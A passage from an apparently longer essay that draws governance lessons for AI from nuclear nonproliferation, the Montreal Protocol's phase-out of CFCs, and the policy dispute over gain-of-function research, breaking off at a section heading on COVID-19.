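Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings they had regularly visited. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, as the rules required, but the rules gave them little means of finding anything else.

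Governments approved a remedy in 1997, the *Additional Protocol*. A country that accepts it must tell inspectors about much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places the country has not declared as nuclear sites and take samples to look for traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. But joining is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline.

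Buyers could also get around export controls by choosing parts that weren't on the control lists or by working through countries outside the suppliers' group. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a firm connected with a European enrichment company and took designs home with him. Pakistan bought many of the parts it needed from Western suppliers, often choosing unlisted ones, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network meanwhile sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries outside the group. In 2003 American and European officials intercepted a cargo bound for Libya, which gave up its programme that December. The following year the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls, though many have been slow to enforce them.

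The clearest failure was in North Korea, even though inspections worked there. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspectors finally measured its material in 1992, the results did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium work from 1994 but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than ten years' warning but could not agree on a measure that would stop it and whose consequences they would accept.

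### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran has tested nearly every part of the system. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. In a 2015 agreement, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stockpile and accept much closer inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

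On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The twelve days of strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that as of 13 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

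Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the Iranian envoy's reply that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Whoever is right, the strikes damaged the plants but left more uncertainty about the uranium. Before the war, inspectors knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where most of it was, and now they don't.

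The same dispute helped prevent the treaty's review conference in New York from agreeing on a statement before it ended on 22 May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to end without one. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", but AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) adds that he said a very important reason for the failure was a clause stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates accused Iran of holding the conference hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) pointed instead to American insistence on including Iran's programme in the text.

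Another, much older grievance concerns disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks about it. Countries that gave up the bomb in 1968 can fairly complain that they have kept their side of the bargain for longer.

A failed conference does not weaken any country's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed (*Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, United Nations, 2026). The treaty survived similar failures in 2015 and 2022, and no new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea. Another country leaving the treaty, as North Korea did, would be more serious.

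### Nine countries instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine do now. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten countries that have acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. He regards the gap between Kennedy's fear and the outcome as an unequivocal success.

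The outcome is good, but Kennedy's number is a poor baseline for judging what the controls achieved. He was warning about what might happen, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. The 31 to 38 weapons programmes that Maas counts are a better baseline, because those governments had at least considered building one. About three-quarters of them ended up without a bomb. There are four competing explanations for this, and each fits some cases badly.

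| Explanation | Why countries held back | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Material controls | They could not get uranium or plutonium of the right kind | Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and no bomb |
| Alliances | A nuclear-armed ally protected them | Britain and France built bombs while in NATO |
| Treaty and norms | They had promised not to, or thought it wrong | Iraq, Libya and North Korea started or continued programmes as members |
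| Lack of demand | They saw little use for a bomb | South Korea and Taiwan wanted one in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure |

South Korea shows how the explanations can combine. It began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw some of its troops. France agreed to sell South Korea a plant for separating plutonium. American officials pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned South Korea that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea agreed to cancel. Without the plant, the programme was slow enough to stop, but South Korea stopped it because it feared losing American protection.

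Statistical studies support most of these explanations. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) found that, from 1945 to 2000, countries in dangerous rivalries were more likely to seek weapons, while those with a great power's protection were less likely. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) looked at such guarantees more closely and also found that they reduced proliferation.

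The treaty is harder to assess, because countries with no interest in a bomb have the least reason to stay out. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to account for countries' reasons for joining and still found that the treaty had a substantial effect. This makes it less likely that governments were merely formalising decisions they had already made.

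*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that countries that received especially sensitive help, such as enrichment technology, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as we would expect if materials are a real obstacle. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that even civilian assistance made countries more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they felt threatened. Atoms for Peace may therefore have created some of the danger that safeguards were meant to contain.

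These results are somewhat uncertain because only ten countries have ever built the bomb, so a few doubtful cases can change a statistical finding, and researchers disagree about when several programmes began. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested a long list of proposed causes and found that few had consistent support across different methods or improved predictions much.

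The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. The change roughly coincides with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls. Hymans mainly blames bad management, because many later projects belonged to dictators who interfered with their scientists. Both causes probably mattered, and having to smuggle parts would have hurt a badly run project more than a well-run one.

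Controls that only delay a bomb programme can still prevent a bomb, because the government may drop the programme before it is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance of this happening because the government loses power, makes peace with a rival or yields to pressure. A seven-year project would have a 48% chance of reaching the end, and a seventeen-year project only 17%. On these assumptions, controls that stretched the work from seven years to seventeen would prevent nearly two-thirds of the bombs that would otherwise have been built.

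Material controls look most valuable when other measures, such as sanctions, can take effect during the delay they cause. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, although sanctions have rarely stopped programmes already under way. North Korea depended very little on the United States, so years of warning achieved much less there than in South Korea.

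The physical obstacle may also be shrinking. The first enrichment plants were enormous, but modern ones, which use centrifuges, can be much smaller and easier to hide. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, reviewed centrifuge work in twenty countries and concluded that many programmes had succeeded with modest resources. He thinks controlling supply will matter less and governments will have to work harder to reduce demand for weapons. South Korea, which has a large nuclear industry and still relies on American protection, may become a test of this. In a survey published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in 2022, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

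## Is it too late once a product is everywhere? CFCs

Governments began to control uranium before most countries had a nuclear industry, but they only agreed to control CFCs worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when most homes in rich countries already contained some. The treaty still ended nearly all CFC production. People who think society can safely wait until a technology is widespread before controlling it often cite this treaty, but how far it supports their view depends on why it worked.

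### A safe gas

The first household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their sleep. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement, the gas now called CFC-12. Midgley worked for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. In 1930 he showed the American Chemical Society that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont set up a joint business to sell it as Freon.

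CFCs were safer than what they replaced by every test known at the time, and they surely saved lives. After the Second World War manufacturers put them in spray cans, insulating foam and car air conditioners, and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them. By the early 1970s world output of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, was growing by about 10% a year.

There was no warning for anyone to ignore. The first chemical theory of how the ozone layer forms appeared in 1930, the same year as Midgley's demonstration, and it did not involve chlorine. Even measuring CFCs in the air did not reveal the problem. The British scientist James Lovelock sailed to the Antarctic and back in 1971 and 1972 with a very sensitive detector and found CFC-11 everywhere he measured. The total roughly matched all the CFC-11 that industry had ever released. He wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable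 hazard".

This is an extreme case of the prediction problem in Collingridge's dilemma, although a regulator in 1930 could have asked where a gas goes if nothing destroys it, which is an easier question than what CFCs would do to ozone. A rule requiring makers to show how a product leaves the environment would have caught CFCs without any knowledge of the upper atmosphere. It would also have kept sulphur dioxide in kitchen refrigerators for some years longer, and the makers would have replied, correctly, that stability made the new gas safe.

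### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

1. CFCs escape from spray cans, foam and leaking machines. They do not dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they stay in the air.
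2. Over several years, air currents carry them into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the world's ozone. High up, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and free a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: $\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: $\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$. The chlorine atom is free again and returns to step 3.

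A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound and washes out of the air. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops, so with less ozone, more of that light would reach people on the ground.

The harm would also continue long after anyone stopped causing it. Let $M$ be the amount of a gas in the air, $E$ the amount people emit each year and $\tau$ the gas's average lifetime. Then:

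$$\frac{dM}{dt} = E - \frac{M}{\tau}$$

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years, and CFC-12 of about 100. If all emissions stopped, 37% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air fifty years later. The amount in the air can also keep rising when emissions are steady. In the mid-1980s the atmosphere contained roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12. About 80,000 tonnes of it broke down each year, while people emitted nearly 400,000 tonnes. Emissions would have had to fall by about 80% to stop the amount from rising.

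For a decade, no measured damage supported the theory, and manufacturers said so. The predictions also kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 7%. It raised the estimate to more than 16% in 1979 and then lowered it twice, to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A government that had waited for the estimates to settle would have concluded in 1984 that the problem was minor.

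In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted the drop. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low readings, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The loss turned out to depend on extreme cold. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026), a ring of winter winds traps frigid air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns.

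Molina and Rowland had the basic chemistry right, but nobody had foreseen where the worst damage would come or how soon.

### A ban on one use

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and they were easy to give up. Many American consumers stopped buying them soon after the 1974 paper, and S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its products. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. The European Community asked for a 30% cut in CFC use in spray cans and capped production capacity at a level well above what its factories were making.

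| Year | World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, as reported by the main producers | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 810,000 tonnes | Molina and Rowland published their theory |
| 1982 | About 600,000 tonnes | Several countries had banned CFC spray cans |
| 1987 | About 810,000 tonnes | Other uses had grown |
| 1990 | Under 500,000 tonnes | The Montreal treaty was in force |

CFC output fell by a quarter and then returned to its earlier level. More CFCs went into car air conditioning, foam and solvents, and Europe and Japan, where most spray cans still contained them, kept increasing their use. The ban had also ended the use that the public could see, which made it harder to interest people in the others.

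The ban helped limit output, which had been doubling about every seven years before its 1974 peak and was no higher thirteen years later. Consumers deserve part of the credit, since production fell by a seventh in 1975, three years before the federal ban, though that was also a recession year. But banning one use could only delay growth as long as people were free to find others.

AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an excerpt from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which finds a similar pattern in warfare. Complete bans on a weapon have tended to last better than complicated rules about how armies may use it. Scharre attributes this to the fact that both sides can recognise a "no gas" rule, whereas they can argue over what "some gas" allows. With CFCs, the bigger problem with restricting only some uses was that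 a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever product it leaks from.

### How the treaty worked

In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna promising to cooperate and study the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 limited five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. It required rich countries to freeze their CFC use at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% below those levels from 1993 and 50% below from 1998.

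The negotiators agreed to this after CFCs were already in wide use, but before anyone had proved that they caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The aircraft measurements that settled the question were still under way that September, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions.

One downstream alternative to a treaty was for people to protect themselves from the sun. In the spring of 1987, newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty, though Hodel said they had misrepresented him. Personal protection was a poor option because it would have required billions of people to change their habits for good, and it would not have protected crops or plankton. White House economists compared the cost of cutting CFCs with the deaths from skin cancer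 it would prevent and found that the benefits were far larger.

A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter, but the gases ended up in hundreds of millions of products. The treaty therefore limited production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could calculate both from factory and customs records, without inspecting the products.

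Each gas had a weight based on its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 and CFC-12 set at 1. The limit applied to the weighted total, so each country could choose which gases to cut. CFC-113, the solvent used in electronics, counted as 0.8. A country could therefore keep 100 tonnes of CFC-12 for refrigeration by giving up 125 tonnes of CFC-113, or the reverse. This mattered to Japan, whose electronics industry relied on the solvent.

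The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, later stop selling CFCs to them, and eventually refuse to import their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. The penalty grew with every country that joined, and staying out soon made little sense for an exporter of cars and electronics such as South Korea.

Poorer countries got ten more years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. China and India thought this inadequate, since rich countries had caused the problem and rich countries' companies would own the replacements. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, members agreed on $695 million for the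 fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

The original limits were too weak, and many delegates knew it. They would have halved emissions, but stabilising the amount of gas in the atmosphere required a cut of 80%. But the treaty let members vote to tighten the timetable for any listed gas after panels of scientists and engineers had reviewed the evidence, without every parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

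In a 1996 paper in *Nature*, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated how much those revisions would limit skin cancer. They calculated that rates in the United States and north-western Europe would quadruple by 2100 with no controls and double under the treaty as signed in 1987. Under the 1992 version, the increase would peak at just under 10% in about 2060. The treaty is a good example of Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct easily, although every revision made the rules stricter, and members might have found it harder to agree on loosening them.

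### Which came first, the treaty or the substitutes?

In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and identified several chemicals that could work, including HFC-134a, which many car air conditioners now use. It wound down the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would probably have cost several times as much as CFCs.

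In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. By then an environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs under the Clean Air Act, and American producers might face domestic rules that, unlike a treaty, would not bind their European rivals. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere's populated latitudes, and on 24 March the company said it would stop making CFCs.

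A common account is that the treaty succeeded because DuPont had the replacements ready and wanted governments to ban the cheap competition. This account has some merit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and earned thin profits, and a company with strong research laboratories could expect to do well from a forced switch to more expensive chemicals.

Benedick (1991), in *Ozone Diplomacy*, argues that the treaty came before the substitutes. He says governments deliberately set targets that industry did not yet know how to meet, and the certainty of a shrinking market made companies invest. The dates mostly support him. DuPont had restarted serious research only in 1986, and factories did not produce HFC-134a on a commercial scale until after the treaty was in force. DuPont's chief executive also resisted a phase-out in March 1988, which he would have had no reason to do if the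 company already had a finished product.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson also rejects the idea that the treaty came about because substitutes were ready, but he gives more weight than Benedick does to what happened afterwards. The treaty's technical panels brought together engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who had a deadline and could learn from one another. They kept finding that they could cut CFC use faster than anyone had assumed, and the treaty's members used their findings to justify the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992. Many of the solutions required no new gas. The telecoms manufacturer Nortel, for example, redesigned its soldering so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning, and reported spending $1 million and saving $4 million.

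Parson's account fits the evidence best, because it explains both why industry resisted in 1987 and why it then moved so quickly.

Governments could set a hard target in 1987 because chemists had identified plausible substitutes for CFCs and were fairly sure that one would work, even though nobody was selling one.

### What the treaty achieved

Countries made just over a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. Output had fallen by nearly nine-tenths by 2000, and after 2010 almost no country reported making any except for exempted uses. The Ozone Secretariat puts the reduction across all ozone-depleting substances covered by the Montreal Protocol at 99.5%. Countries have complied with the protocol far better than with any other environmental treaty.

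In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modeled a world without the treaty to estimate the harm it averted, assuming that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, when the midday summer sun in a city like Washington would burn skin in about five minutes. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

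These figures have a weakness similar to that of Kennedy's twenty-five nuclear powers. They assume that production would have kept growing by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, but people would probably not have allowed that while the ozone disappeared. Some governments would have acted alone, as several had by banning CFCs in spray cans. The simulations are better read as estimates of the harm CFCs could have done than of the harm this treaty prevented. Even a small fraction of that harm would have been enormous, though, and separate national measures such as the spray-can bans had achieved little.

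Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. The UN's weather agency, citing the 2022 scientific assessment, says ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). A new assessment is almost complete, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole somewhat later, in the 2070s.

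The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows very little about the ozone layer's recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. That hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and Newman estimates that the same weather would have made it 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. Chlorine levels have fallen by about a third since then.

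### Catching the cheats

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling about half as fast as it had been before 2012. Everyone had expected some emissions, because old foam and refrigerators leak. But when the scientists solved the earlier equation for $E$, using the amount of CFC-11 in the air, how fast it was changing and how long the gas lasts, they found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes while countries were reporting almost no production.

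Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam makers in China, and several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its checks. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

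The extra emissions were less than 4% of world production in 1987, and if they had continued, they would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by years but not prevented it. But nobody noticed them for about six years. Nobody could confidently locate the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world are too far from any monitoring station.

That gap may be widening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations in the Global South and stronger measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on either. Scientists also detect higher emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report.

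Some of the remaining leaks are legal because the treaty exempts CFCs that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions from this source than expected.

### The substitutes' side effect

Industry replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which damage ozone much less, and then with HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not damage it. However, HFCs warm the climate. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12 is roughly 10,000 times, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But people kept buying more air conditioners, and by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year.

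Members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this by amending the treaty again. After seven years of negotiation, they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to phase HFCs down. Under the timetable in *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026), rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries starts later and has until 2047 to reach 85%.

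Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to prevent about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

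Negotiators used the ozone treaty to regulate HFCs, even though HFCs do not harm ozone, because its system of controls already worked. Limiting what a few factories make is easier than limiting what millions of machines leak, as the climate treaties would have had to do. The amendment came nearly thirty years after the original treaty, and it required members to admit that their own solution had created a problem. If they had been unable to amend the treaty, they would have had to choose between protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate.

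### The price of waiting, and the luck

Because skin cancer takes decades to develop, people who were children when the ozone layer was thinnest, around the turn of the century, will suffer much of the harm from the delay. Slaper's peak of nearly 10% in about 2060 is a rough measure of that harm, and represents a great many cancers. Much of it was avoidable even after 1974. Scientists now hope to return ozone to its 1980 level. If governments had banned all production of CFCs in the late 1970s, rather than just their use in spray cans, the Antarctic hole would probably have stayed small.

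By the decision rule, late control of CFCs still did very well. Skin cancer increases by 300% in Slaper's unrestricted case and by 10% in his 1992 case, which suggests that $a_L$, the share of harm that late action averted, was above 95%. The comparison is loose because the two peaks fall in different years. $K_L$ was also lower than almost anyone had predicted. On those numbers, an early control would have been worth imposing in 1930 only if it had been very cheap or the danger very likely.

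The CFC case supports acting late, but gives little support for relying on downstream action. The successful control limited production, while the one closest to regulating use only delayed growth.

Circumstances that nobody chose also helped. The harm built up over decades, so there was time to argue, and it faded once people stopped adding to it. Some harms from AI may not behave this way. Scientists could measure the harm only because Lovelock had built his detector for other purposes and because British researchers had recorded ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, long before anyone had a practical reason to do so.

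Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the world was also lucky that chemists had built their refrigerants around chlorine. They could have used bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. If they had, he thought, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

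## Will science restrain itself? Gain-of-function research

Unlike the chemists who invented CFCs, who had no reason to suspect they were harmful, scientists who do the disputed kind of gain-of-function research know that their work could make a pathogen more dangerous. They are often trying to find out how that might happen in nature. They hope to spot the next pandemic before it starts, but their critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start one. Researchers and the US government have been arguing since 2011 about who should hold back, and from what.

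### The bird-flu papers

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced flu viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. NIH had helped fund both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

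Once the experiments were finished, only their publication could still be controlled. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. But health officials in countries with bird flu wanted those details to watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and nobody had a system for sharing them only with selected people. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

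A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the American biosecurity board read revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, then granted it. Both papers were in print by the end of June. Szilard had tried to stop physicists publishing before the crucial measurements existed. The board had even less chance of success because it intervened after the experiments were done.

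Meanwhile 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced in January 2012 that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and no signatory is known to have broken it. As in the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, the field was small and its leaders had signed. But the earlier pause ended when biologists at Asilomar agreed on rules, whereas the flu researchers ended theirs in January 2013 because they thought they had explained the benefits of the work and governments had had time to respond. Scientists who thought the experiments should never happen had not changed their minds.

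### How likely is an escape?

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University tried to put a number on the danger. American records from 2004 to 2010 suggested about two infections among staff for every 1,000 years of work in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. Models of epidemics suggested that if the germ spread easily between people, one infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. The yearly chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic was therefore roughly:

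$$0.002 \times (0.05 \text{ to } 0.6) \approx 0.0001 \text{ to } 0.001$$

For ten laboratories working for ten years, that comes to between 1% and 10%. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the yearly chance by the number of people a pandemic might kill and got an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how deadly an altered virus would be in people.

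Fouchier objected that the infections in those records involved other germs, in laboratories that often took fewer precautions than his. His staff had vaccines, protective equipment and a quarantine plan. He estimated how often each safeguard would fail, multiplied the estimates, and concluded that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for an average laboratory.

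Fouchier was right that an average can be unfair to a very careful laboratory. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and it is hard to believe any human organisation is that reliable. Multiplying small probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently, and an ordinary mistake can defeat several at once. In early 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and posted it to another government laboratory, a mistake that gloves and air filters do not guard against. The lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range seems much nearer the truth than Fouchier's figure, although there is too little data to say how near.

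Pathogens do escape from laboratories. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one. In 1977 a flu strain that had vanished in the 1950s came back almost unchanged and spread around the world, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Scientists had not enhanced either virus, so these cases are evidence about escapes but not about how an enhanced virus would behave.

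The risk could still be worth taking if the research prevented enough deaths. Defenders of the research point out that public health agencies score animal flu viruses by how likely they are to cause a pandemic, and use the scores to decide which vaccines to prepare. Gain-of-function experiments help the agencies interpret what they see in a new virus. Lipsitch and his colleague Alison Galvani replied that safer research could answer most of the same questions, and that scientists who discover one way a virus might become dangerous learn little about the many other ways it could happen in nature.

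Suppose that natural flu pandemics occur about three times a century and that one from a laboratory would be just as bad. By a rough calculation, a laboratory's work would have to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by a third of one percent to offset its accident risk at the low estimate, and by more than 3% at the high estimate. A very useful laboratory could conceivably achieve a third of one percent, but more than 3% is a lot to expect of one laboratory, particularly since countries have often failed to act on warnings they already had.

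### From a funding pause to a review panel

In the summer of 2014 the CDC revealed the H5N1 mistake and a separate accident in which dozens of its staff might have inhaled anthrax. Government scientists also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about safety harder to accept. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

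NIH identified 21 affected projects and later exempted 10 of them. Several of the exempted projects dealt with MERS, which was then infecting people in the Middle East. So the first definition covered about twice as many projects as the government wanted to stop.

The funding pause lasted three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, replaced it with a review framework. If NIH staff thought a project they wanted to fund might produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, they referred it to a panel in the department. The panel reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. Two were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. The panel cleared both, and the public learned of the approvals from journalists at *Science* in 2019.

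That the panel reviewed only three projects would be reassuring if very few scientists wanted to do such work. But other projects may have escaped review, which would be alarming. The framework left out surveillance and vaccine development, and NIH staff decided which of NIH's own projects to send to a panel that might stop them. Because the panel met in private and did not publish its reasoning, outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. In early 2023 the biosecurity board recommended that the government widen the definition of research that required review.

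### COVID-19 and the executive order

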